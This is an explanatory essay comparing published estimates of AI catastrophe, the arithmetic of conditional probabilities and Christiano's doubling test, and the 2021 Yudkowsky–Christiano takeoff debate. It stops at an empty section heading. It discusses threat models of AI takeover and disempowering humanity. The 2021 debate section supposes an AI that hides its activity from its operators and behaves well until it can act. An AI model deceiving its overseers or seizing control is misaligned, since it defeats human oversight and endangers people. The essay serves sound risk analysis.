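# How much estimates of AI catastrophe change when a fast takeoff is not assumed

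## What fast takeoff means and how it enters an estimate of catastrophe

In writing about AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last. Some writers expect days or months and others expect years. Those who expect a shorter takeoff mostly give higher probabilities of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them also expect more difficulty with alignment, which means building capable AI systems that do not pursue goals their makers did not intend. A reader cannot tell from a single published probability how much comes from the expected speed and how much from the expected difficulty of alignment.

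Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agree on much about AI risk. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup which people have little opportunity to resist. He also thought the world would probably become unrecognizable within years, and possibly months, of feeling a large impact from AI. He disagreed with Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp capability gains, and with stories in which a single failure by an extraordinarily powerful AI rapidly ends everything. Christiano argued that before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would already have either killed people in more mundane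 ways or radically advanced human research.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about more than takeoff. Christiano also thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment by experimenting on existing systems, and that Yudkowsky is too sure the problem is hard given how little effort society has put into it. So Yudkowsky's greater pessimism has at least two possible sources. They aren't independent, because how much people can learn from weaker systems depends partly on how long those systems exist before stronger ones arrive.

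### Speed, jumps and feedback

The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have changed over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, uses "slow" for a view in which the world goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because when he asked people who argued for a fast or slow takeoff what they meant, they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

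Broadly, a fast takeoff is one so quick that society has little time to react. In a slow takeoff, very powerful AI transforms the world for years before overwhelmingly powerful AI exists. To interpret a particular estimate, readers also need to know what its author counts as fast, and it helps to know whether the author means calendar time, jumps in ability, or AI speeding up AI research. People often treat these as one thing, but each can occur without the others.

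Progress can be continuous and still be what most people would call fast. If some measure of ability doubles every month, it grows without any jumps, and after a year it is 4,096 times its starting value. Jumps have also happened without a takeoff. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it shocked much of the world, but no leap to general superhuman ability followed.

Someone who does not assume a fast takeoff may still be assuming an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. People readily identify this loop with a fast takeoff, but Cotra describes it as part of both the fast and the slow view. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a loop in software alone. Within months this produces AI of unfathomable ability, which then takes months, weeks or even days to create technology that would have taken humans centuries.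 On the slow view, the loop gets going only once AI has also automated the physical side of its own production, so growth is more gradual and people outside the AI companies see physical signs of it earlier.

Gradual causes can also have abrupt effects. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission as an example. As a little uranium is added to a pile, the number of new neutrons per neutron rises smoothly from just under one to just over one. At 0.99, a population of 1,000 neutrons almost vanishes after a thousand generations, while at 1.01 it grows to about 21 million. Yudkowsky and Soares think human intelligence crossed some threshold of this kind, since human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise look much alike. They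 also admit that nobody knows where such a threshold would lie for AI. The fission example is good evidence that continuous progress can have abrupt effects, but weaker evidence about when, or whether, this will happen with AI.

### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on growth in world output, which avoids the terms "human-level" and "superintelligence". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

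Economic history mostly follows the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such times only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

A path can be continuous and still fail the test. As an invented example, suppose world output is the sum of human output, which stays at 100, and AI output, which grows by the same factor every year. The table shows two such worlds, one in which AI output grows 2.5-fold a year and one in which it grows fourfold.

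| Year | AI output (2.5-fold growth) | World output | AI output (fourfold growth) | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 105.1 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 112.8 | 0.8 | 100.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 132 | 3.1 | 103.1 |
| 3 | 80 | 180 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 500 | 600 | 200 | 300 |

In both worlds, output first doubles within a single year between year 4 and year 5. The takeoff is slow with 2.5-fold growth, because output had already nearly tripled over the four years before that, and fast with fourfold growth, because output had risen by only half. AI output never jumps in either world. The worlds differ in how long AI is a noticeable part of world output before it dominates.

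The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises this objection to the test, and in a reply beneath it Christiano estimated the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes as AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI has gone from almost nothing to 100 percent, and with some ordinary human growth, total output has slightly more than doubled. So in this simple model, AI output has to grow more than about threefold a year for the takeoff to be fast. People and AI systems working together probably produce more than the sum of what each would alone, which raises output earlier and makes a slow takeoff more likely. Heavy reinvestment of AI labor in AI research makes a fast takeoff more likely, because progress then speeds up while AI is still a small part of the economy.

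The test measures economic output, which is only a proxy for danger. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disputed whether the test captures their disagreement at all, because Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until a sudden catastrophe.

### From takeoff to a probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In an invented example, someone considers 100 possible futures equally likely. Takeoff is fast in 40 of them and slow in the other 60. Catastrophe happens in 30 of the fast futures and 12 of the slow ones.

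To find the probability of catastrophe given a fast takeoff, ignore the slow futures entirely and count among the fast ones: 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. The same procedure for the slow futures gives 12 out of 60, or 20 percent. With C for catastrophe, F for a fast takeoff and S for a slow one, the usual notation is P(C|F) = 0.75 and P(C|S) = 0.20, where the vertical bar stands for "given". For the overall probability, count the catastrophes in all 100 futures. There are 42. In symbols,

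P(C) = P(F)·P(C|F) + P(S)·P(C|S)

which here comes to 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42.

The formula holds only if every future falls into exactly one of the two branches. Cotra suspects that most people who are skeptical of extinction risk expect no takeoff, and that they think AI that automates science would speed research up modestly or just keep it from stagnating. A forecaster can put these no-takeoff futures in S, which makes S look safer, give them a third term, or make the whole estimate conditional on a takeoff happening. The line between F and S matters as well. If one forecaster defines a fast takeoff as "within months" and another as "fails the doubling test", their values of P(C|S) describe different sets of futures, and comparing them directly is misleading.

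Readers also cannot work out the separate estimates from the headline number alone. A second imaginary forecaster might also give a fast takeoff a 40 percent chance, but put the chance of catastrophe at 45 percent if the takeoff is fast and 40 percent if it is slow. The total is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, the same as the first forecaster's, even though the first put the chance of catastrophe after a slow takeoff at only 20 percent.

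### Three ways of not assuming a fast takeoff

Estimating the risk "without assuming a fast takeoff" can mean three different things: assuming a slow takeoff, giving a fast one less weight, or not using a fast takeoff as a premise.

Supposing a slow takeoff means discarding the 40 fast futures and reporting P(C|S), which is 20 percent for the first forecaster. This is the probability of catastrophe if the takeoff is slow, and even someone who is nearly sure it will be fast can estimate it. Deleting the fast term from the formula leaves 0.12, the probability that the takeoff is slow *and* catastrophe follows. Dividing this by 0.60, the probability of a slow takeoff, gives 0.20. It is an easy mistake to skip the division and report 0.12.

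Assuming a slow takeoff also changes other beliefs. Cotra notes that a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for AI that can fully automate science. If so, slow-takeoff futures differ from fast ones partly in how many years researchers had to prepare, so P(C|S) is a poor guide to what would happen if someone slowed a given takeoff.

Suppose instead that the first forecaster reads good arguments for a slow takeoff and cuts P(F) from 40 percent to 10, leaving both conditional probabilities alone. The overall estimate becomes 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.255. Unlike an estimate that assumes no fast takeoff, this all-things-considered estimate still includes the fast branch. It fell by 16.5 percentage points, which is the 30-point cut in P(F) multiplied by the 0.55 gap between the two conditional probabilities. For the second forecaster that gap is only 0.05, so the same large change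 in P(F) lowers the overall estimate only from 42 percent to 40.5.

Many arguments for AI catastrophe have used a fast takeoff as a premise, and one can ask whether the conclusion still follows without it. The answer does not by itself give a probability of catastrophe. One can also leave out the premise without believing that takeoff will be slow or changing P(F), the probability of a fast takeoff.

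*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a little calculus to show that safeguards can fall behind AI without an abrupt leap. It places the capability of AI and the capability of the means of controlling it on a common scale, and defines G as the first minus the second. G increases whenever AI capability rises faster than control, even if both curves are smooth. For example, if AI gains five points a year and control gains four, G grows by one point a year. The paper notes that a growing gap can stay small or never reach the point at which control fails, and that one would still have to explain how the capabilities cause harm and why the harm would be permanent.

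Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that a very fast, self-improving takeoff is decently likely, but that their case depends only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They think speed affects how soon humanity has to act but has little effect on the outcome. In the formula's terms, they hold that P(C|F) and P(C|S) are both very high. If they are right, P(F) hardly changes the estimate of catastrophe.

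Clara Collier disagrees in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book. The book claims that humanity gets only one real try at aligning a superintelligence and so cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier argues that this claim assumes present systems are too different from a superintelligence for studying them to teach us anything. She finds that very hard to believe without some radical discontinuity, and argues that if progress is continuous, there will be more than one try. She still worries about superintelligent AI, but she thinks doom is not certain without such a discontinuity. The supplement does not really answer this objection, because it gives no separate reason why years of work on weaker systems would fail to help. Collier also allows that progress might be relatively fast and still continuous, which by her reasoning would still leave more than one try.

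## Putting published estimates on a common footing

Forecasters often call their probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)", but they don't agree on what counts as doom. *Varieties of Doom* distinguishes seven outcomes that people call doom. In one, machines outdo people at everything and leave them without a purpose. In another, a new species of AI wipes people out. Its author used to say 12 percent in private but declined to give a number in public, because many people think anyone whose number is above 10 percent must support certain policies.

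Before comparing two estimates, a reader has to check what event each one describes, what period it covers, whether it is conditional on powerful AI arriving, and whether it accounts for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. A mismatch on any of these can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree, or hide a real disagreement.

### Christiano's answers to different questions

Christiano's *My views on doom* (April 2023) gives answers to several versions of the question, including a 22 percent probability of an AI takeover. He defines a takeover as a world governed by AI systems in which people failed to build ones that share their values. Fifteen of the 22 points cover takeovers by systems that humans build, including any that happen before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. The other 7 cover futures in which those systems don't take over but build still smarter AI,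 and a takeover comes later.

Paul Christiano estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, which he defines as AI that can make human labor obsolete. AI takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points. The other 9 are for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism during a period of rapid change.

His highest number, 46 percent, is for humanity having irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of powerful AI. It is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without a takeover, and 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy. His total for mass death is 20 percent, but the other 11 points are already included in the 22 for takeover.

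Christiano expects most people to survive in about half of takeovers. He explained in the comments that AI systems might care about humans a little, for any of several reasons. Anyone who reads "takeover" as "everyone dies" will overstate the number of deaths he expects from takeover by about a factor of two.

People who knew Christiano's work well had misread his estimate. One commenter, who put the probability of an irreversibly ruined future at 80 to 90 percent, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20 percent than to 50. Correcting that mistake reduced the apparent gap between them from around 65 percentage points to around 40, without either of them changing their mind.

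### The distance from Yudkowsky

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95 percent. The figure comes from a collection on the website of the campaign group PauseAI, where the estimates don't all use the same definition. Christiano's figures of 15, 22 and 46 percent are 80, 73 and 49 percentage points below 95 percent, respectively.

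Percentage points understate differences near certainty, so odds give a clearer comparison. Taking Yudkowsky's probability as 95 percent gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of catastrophe. Christiano's 15 percent gives odds of about 1 to 6, and his 46 percent gives odds close to even. Yudkowsky's odds are about 108 times Christiano's on the narrowest reading (15 percent) and about 22 times on the broadest (46 percent).

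For judging how much takeoff and alignment difficulty matter, the best counterpart to Yudkowsky's estimate is Christiano's 22 percent for AI takeover, which leaves a gap of about 73 points to explain. Christiano's 11 percent for a takeover in which most people die is closer to the outcome Yudkowsky expects, that misaligned AI kills everyone. But part of the resulting 84-point gap comes from what AI systems would do with people after taking over, which is a separate question from takeoff speed. Christiano's 46 percent includes 24 points for wars, dystopias and other failures that involve no AI takeover, so using it would narrow the gap for reasons that have little to do with Yudkowsky's argument.

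Growiec and Prettner put Christiano's estimate at "about 50%" and Yudkowsky's at almost 100 percent. The first figure is a reasonable rounding of Christiano's 46 percent, but that is not a probability of extinction. A reader who took both numbers as probabilities of extinction would think the two estimates were much closer than they are.

Estimates are also harder to compare when doom is defined by the value of the future. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, puts doom at 50 percent by 2050. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he defines it as the permanent loss of more than 99 percent of the value the future could have had. *Varieties of Doom* considers a future in which a humanlike AI species kills everyone and then settles the universe, and values it at 70 percent of what humans could have achieved. Humans go extinct in that future, but whether it is doom by Shapira's definition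 depends on whether value enjoyed by the AI successors counts.

### Dates, and whether powerful AI arrives

Shapira's estimate is for disaster by 2050, and he thinks it may be as much as 40 percent likely by the early 2030s. Christiano's estimate covers the ten years after powerful AI is built, whenever that happens. If AI progress stalled for thirty years, Shapira's estimate would have to fall a long way, but Christiano's might not change.

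The choice of date can change an estimate more than most disagreements between people do. One reader of Christiano's post puts the overall chance of doom at 60 percent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10 percent. The two numbers are consistent because doom can come after 2050 or leave people alive.

To put a date on an estimate like Christiano's, a forecaster also needs a probability for when powerful AI arrives. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to powerful AI arriving before 2040 and accepts Christiano's 46 percent chance of a ruined future if it does. The probability of a ruined future by 2050 is then at least 0.60 × 0.46, or about 28 percent. It could be somewhat higher, because AI that arrives in the 2040s might also ruin the future before 2050.

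Growiec and Prettner separate the arrival of AI from the danger once it has arrived. They write p₁ for the probability that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the chosen period. If it arrives, it takes over decision-making with probability p₂. An AI that takes over is misaligned with probability p₃, and if it is aligned at the start, p₄ is the probability that its goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them. This gives

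p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They use the formula to invent scenarios whose totals roughly match well-known people's estimates, and warn readers not to attribute the individual values to those people. In "Radically Agnostic", all four probabilities are 0.5 and the total is 19 percent. In "Machines of Loving Grace", transformative AI is certain to arrive (p₁ = 1), p₂ and p₃ are both 0.3, p₄ is 0.5, and the total is 20 percent. The totals are almost identical, but the probability of doom if transformative AI does arrive, found by dividing each total by p₁, is about 38 percent in the first scenario and 20 percent in the second.

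The same problem arises with two real estimates of 1 in 10. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also put the risk at 1 in 10, but only if longtermists, people who give priority to the long-run future, did nothing about it. Supposing that their work could halve the risk, he arrived at 1 in 20. Ord's estimate allowed for the possibility that AI with general human-level ability would not arrive at all, and it rose to 1 in 5 if such AI was developed this century. When Shah compared their views, he thought that they didn't disagree much, but on any common footing their estimates were further apart than the matching figures suggested.

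### Whether people try to prevent it

A 20 percent estimate of AI catastrophe could mean that the danger is modest, or that it is severe but people will probably deal with it. The two cases call for different responses. In the second case, a forecaster who leaves out people's efforts to deal with the danger will report a much higher number than one who includes them.

Christiano's published figures take into account efforts to avoid an AI takeover. When commenters asked about a scenario in which nobody made any such effort, he put the probability of a takeover by systems that humans build at about 50 percent, compared with his usual 15 percent. If people went on making no effort indefinitely, and nothing else went wrong, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90 percent likely. He doubted that the assumption of no effort was fully coherent. Companies want products that work, and it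 is hard to say which of their ordinary precautions the assumption would rule out.

Comparing his 50 percent directly with Yudkowsky's 95 would misleadingly shrink the gap to 45 points, because the 50 percent figure assumes that nobody tries, while Yudkowsky expects people to try and fail.

A similar confusion arose in the comments. One person gave a probability above 95 percent for a very bad outcome if AI governance was nonexistent or mostly ineffective, and Christiano replied with his 50 percent. The commenter then explained that the condition meant people's efforts had proved inadequate to the actual size of the danger, not that nobody had tried. That condition already assumes most of what would make the outcome bad, so a high number is much less surprising. Christiano still thought there was a real disagreement, since he had not been persuaded by the arguments for takeover as a strong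 default.

Shah's best-known number comes from a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts. The write-up, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, gave a 90 percent chance that AI systems would be "safe" without additional intervention. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that the number was circulating in three versions. Shah had been asked whether things would go well by default, without additional safety work by people like him, and the write-up changed this to whether AI systems would be safe. The third and narrowest version was only that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. Depending on the version, the remaining 10 percent could therefore mean anything from extinction through hostile AI to things not going well in general.

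In *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the first AI systems past that point would want to eliminate humanity if companies cared about safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, and a 20 percent chance with the effort companies are making now. If those systems don't eliminate people, he sees a 30 percent chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a terrible regime or a nuclear war on the way.

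If that 30 percent is a conditional probability, it applies to the remaining 80 percent of futures and adds 24 points. Alexander's total for any ruined future is then about 44 percent, and Christiano's is 46 percent. Alexander puts the chance of AI turning on humanity at 20 percent and Christiano puts it at 22 percent, and both say about 50 percent if there is little or no effort at safety. These estimates don't cover exactly the same events, because an AI can take over without wanting to eliminate anyone, and companies in Alexander's scenario still do whatever safety work is profitable. Even so, comparing Alexander's 20 percent with Christiano's 46 percent would wrongly suggest that they disagree.

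Alexander's treatment of a pause is another reason not to take these numbers literally. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. If a pause removed the risk entirely, his 20 percent estimate would drop to 12. He leaves it at 20, partly because a pause is more likely in futures that were going well anyway, and partly because it may only delay the danger. He suspects his real numbers with and without the possibility of a pause are a few points either side of 20, and he rounds both to 20.

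### The estimates side by side

Many of the other well-known estimates come with less explanation. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI that would learn as brains do, gave 90 percent in Liron Shapira's 2025 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*. Shapira still described Byrnes's estimate as high in a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*. Growiec and Prettner list 70 percent for Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, again from the PauseAI collection.

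Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover at about 35 percent in 2025, and argued in the same discussion that a few years of roughly human-level AI would make takeover much less likely. That year, in a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 percent as an example. Soares makes a conditional claim in the book, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

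Shah's most recent statement does not include a percentage. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible and said he had seen no compelling argument that it happens by default.

| Author | Date | Takeoff view | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Listed in 2026 | Fast takeoff likely, but not needed for his argument | Doom, chiefly extinction | None given | Above 95% |
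| Soares | 2025 | Same as Yudkowsky | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None given | Near certain, no percentage |
| Byrnes | August 2025 | Very fast, after a new kind of AI appears | Doom, not defined | None given | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | Listed in 2026 | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence in *AI 2027* | Doom, not defined | None given | 70% |
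| Shapira | 2026 | Sudden breakthroughs; 10% chance of a very fast takeoff within a year or two | Loss of over 99% of future value | By 2050 | 50% |
| Shlegeris | 2025 | Years of roughly human-level AI are plausible | AI takeover | None given | About 35% |
| Christiano (history) | April 2023 | Continuous, over years | AI takeover | Nearly all within ten years of powerful AI | 22% |
| Christiano (history) | April 2023 | Continuous, over years | Any irreversibly ruined future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
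| Alexander | About 2026 | Median of four years from AI that can do most office work to AI above the best humans | AI that wants to eliminate humanity and can | When AI first passes the point of no return | 20% |
| MacAskill | 2025 | Wants measures to slow an intelligence explosion | AI takeover | None given | 1–40% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Not given with the estimate | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
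| Shah | December 2025 | Intelligence explosion likely, over several years | Catastrophic misalignment | None given | Unlikely, no percentage |
| Shah (history) | 2019 | Gradual | AI not safe, without additional intervention | None given | 10% |

The rows marked as history need particular care. Christiano gave his numbers six weeks after the release of GPT-4 and did not account for the AI agents that now do a day's programming by themselves. Shah's 10 percent estimate is older than any chatbot in wide use. His 2025 view is compatible with that number, but also with 3 or 25 percent. The listings for Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo are recent, but the numbers they repeat may be much older.

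### Where the pattern breaks

People who expect a fast takeoff are mostly near the top of the table, and people who expect a slower one are mostly near the bottom, with exceptions in both directions.

Ben Goertzel, who helped organize research on human-level AI as a field, expects such AI to become superintelligent within months. He is optimistic that superintelligence will be good for people, and argues this with Shapira in *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*. MacAskill takes an intelligence explosion seriously enough to want to slow it down, yet his range for the probability of catastrophe goes as low as 1 percent. Neither man treats a very rapid rise in ability as enough to make catastrophe likely.

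Shah is harder to classify because he agrees with Yudkowsky that an intelligence explosion will probably happen, but is closer to Christiano on how much time society will have to react. He thinks AI could advance very quickly in calendar time during an explosion, but he told Wiblin that he expects progress to remain smooth relative to the computing power and labor going into it. He also thinks the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient, so several years should pass between them and a full explosion.

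Among those who expect gradual progress, Shlegeris puts the probability of AI takeover at 35 percent, and Christiano puts the probability of a ruined future of any kind at 46 percent. Both figures are very high, and neither can depend on assuming a fast takeoff. More than half of Christiano's 46 percentage points involve no AI takeover, so a slow takeoff wouldn't obviously reduce them. A longer period of rapid change might even give people more time to start a war or make a commitment they can't undo.

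Byrnes fits the pattern, with a fast takeoff and a high estimate, but his reasons for the two overlap, which makes the pattern hard to interpret. *Foom & Doom 1* describes "foom" as a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. Byrnes expects this because he thinks today's language models will level off and a different, more brain-like kind of AI will replace them. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that alignment will be hard for the same underlying reason. Byrnes thinks language models seem basically nice because they learn mostly by imitating what people write. He expects the new systems to get their goals from rewards alone and, by default, to treat people as a resource to exploit.

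Byrnes calls estimates of 50 percent or less bizarrely over-optimistic, a criticism he directs at researchers who assume that future AI will resemble language models. So his takeoff view and most of his pessimism both come from his belief about the next kind of AI. He would still expect the new systems to be ruthless even if he thought they would arrive gradually. Both views might shift if he became convinced that language models would reach superintelligence, but he would still worry, because he expects further training by reward to erode their niceness.

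Kokotajlo and Alexander are another useful pair because both worked on *AI 2027*. Alexander says he expects things to move somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, but he gives a 25 percent chance that AI passes the best humans within a year of being able to do most office work. Kokotajlo's listed estimate of doom is 70 percent and Alexander's is 20. Some of that gap may arise because the listing doesn't define doom. A modest difference over speed seems unlikely to explain the rest, and Alexander describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety.

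### What so few estimates can show

Seven people in the table have a fairly clear view of takeoff speed and give a percentage for takeover or something close to it. Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Kokotajlo expect a fast takeoff, and Shlegeris, Christiano, Alexander and Shah expect a slower one. The three who expect a fast takeoff also give the three highest estimates. If takeoff views had nothing to do with the estimates, this would happen 1 time in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three people out of seven.

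That calculation would be meaningful if the seven were a random and independent sample, but they are neither. They are well known partly because they argued with one another about this subject, and a debate attracts people whose views form a recognizable side. Someone who expects a fast takeoff and a good outcome is less likely to join the argument, and including Goertzel would break the clean separation. People who think the idea is silly rarely publish a takeoff forecast. For example, Growiec and Prettner list the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent. *Varieties of Doom* is missing because it presents a view but deliberately does not express it as a number.

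The forecasters also learned from each other. Shapira came across Yudkowsky's writing at 20 and says he agrees with him on almost everything important. But Shapira's estimate is 50 percent, at least 45 points below Yudkowsky's, which suggests that two people can agree on nearly all of an argument and still report very different numbers.

Shapira says he gives 50 percent to show how wrong he thinks people at 0.01 percent are, and he would accept a change of tens of points in either direction. Alexander admits he may be attached to 20 percent because it sounds neither too high nor too low. Christiano asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Differences of ten points between people in the middle of the table are therefore not worth explaining, but the difference between 22 and 95 percent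 is far too large to be this kind of noise.

Some of the imprecision in an estimate is not visible in the headline number. One person who replied to Christiano with his own estimates gave 24 percent to takeover, 31 percent to doom of any kind, 36 percent to things turning out fine, and the remaining 33 percent to futures that fit none of his categories. Leaving out those uncategorized futures and rescaling the rest raises takeover to 36 percent and doom to 46 percent. Most forecasters don't say whether they have rescaled their estimates in this way.

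Even in a much larger sample of the same sort, comparing total estimates couldn't separate the effect of expecting a fast takeoff from the effect of thinking alignment is hard, because the two beliefs so often go together. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect a fast takeoff and think alignment is very hard, while Shah and Alexander expect a slower takeoff and are more hopeful about alignment. The most informative estimate would come from someone who firmly expects a slow takeoff but thinks alignment is nearly hopeless. If that person put the chance of takeover at 90 percent, takeoff speed would look much less important. Nobody in the table combines those views, and the highest takeover estimate from anyone there who expects a slower takeoff is Shlegeris's 35 percent.

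## What Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021, and whether their numbers moved

If Yudkowsky's pessimism comes largely from expecting a fast takeoff, a long argument about takeoff should have changed someone's estimate of the risk, or at least shown what would change it. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in a chatroom in the autumn of 2021, and MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky founded, published the logs almost unedited. They debated on September 14 and 15, continued with Ajeya Cotra between September 20 and 24, and then talked on and off from October 19 to November 27. The published series also includes Yudkowsky's debates with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and with Rohin Shah, mostly about how hard alignment is.

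### Slightly weaker AI

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which contains his doubling test, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would make the economy grow almost as fast as the better one would, and give its owners almost as much military power. An AI able to overpower everyone would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

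Christiano also argued from investors' incentives. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world, because the owner would have earned six months of enormous profits. He applied the same reasoning to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A rival could have spent less earlier, gained a fairly large military advantage, and used it before the first company was ready.

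Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems come first, but in his first conversation with Christiano he denied that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. As examples, he said that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first airplane weren't airplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

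An AI's strategy could add another jump. Suppose one AI can hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators, and a slightly better one can hide everything. The weaker AI has a reason to wait and behave well, while the stronger one has a reason to act. The operators might see nothing alarming until the final improvement, even though the ability to hide had grown smoothly.

These examples show that similar technology can have very different effects, but not how often that happens. Christiano's claim was about what usually happens when many people are already spending heavily on a problem, and few people were working on Bitcoin's problem before Bitcoin. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive AI might also come from a neglected approach, one that almost nobody worked on even while companies spent a trillion dollars on AI in general. He thought Christiano could rule that out only by assuming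 that everyone would know the right path in advance and already be investing in it, which is not how Yudkowsky thinks technology usually develops. He thought everyone would die even if that assumption held.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already suggested why. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, and a trait that isn't selected for can change very quickly as a by-product of something else. AI developers do try to make each system useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

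Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about intelligence. Natural selection turned an ape much like a chimpanzee into a human by adding fairly few genes. Brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear reactors. So there is at least one design for a mind in which a small addition hugely widens its abilities, and AI researchers could come across another. He conceded that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated corrections, may follow a smoother path because it picks up enormous numbers of shallow patterns.

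Human evolution is good evidence that abilities can broaden suddenly, but weak evidence of how likely this is in AI, because it is a single case and evolution was selecting for something else. Christiano's explanation gives a reason to expect AI to be different, but it doesn't show that AI will double the world economy over four years before becoming overwhelmingly powerful, which his own test for a slow takeoff requires.

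### Regulation and economic growth

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at around 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. He thought AI would be useful before then, but that governments and slow-moving companies would keep most of its usefulness out of the economy. He and Christiano discussed vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day. Most of the delay comes from approval, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. AI also can't build houses where building them is illegal. Yudkowsky suggested that the company about to end the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

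Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and data centers. Some governments might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, and that their regulators make almost exactly the same mistakes.

This disagreement limits how well the doubling test measures danger. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI could become steadily more capable for years while output stayed near its trend. The takeoff would then count as fast under the test, even though people would have had years to study the AI. A forecaster could therefore give a fast takeoff a high probability because planning laws and drug approval hold back output, without expecting any jump in what AI can do.

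Near the end of the first night, Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable AI, even if they could come out of nowhere with one that ended the world. He now understood Yudkowsky's view differently, but he gave no sign of finding it more plausible. The update also ruled out most of the bets he had hoped to make, because money was their only general measure of whether an AI mattered.

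### Self-improvement

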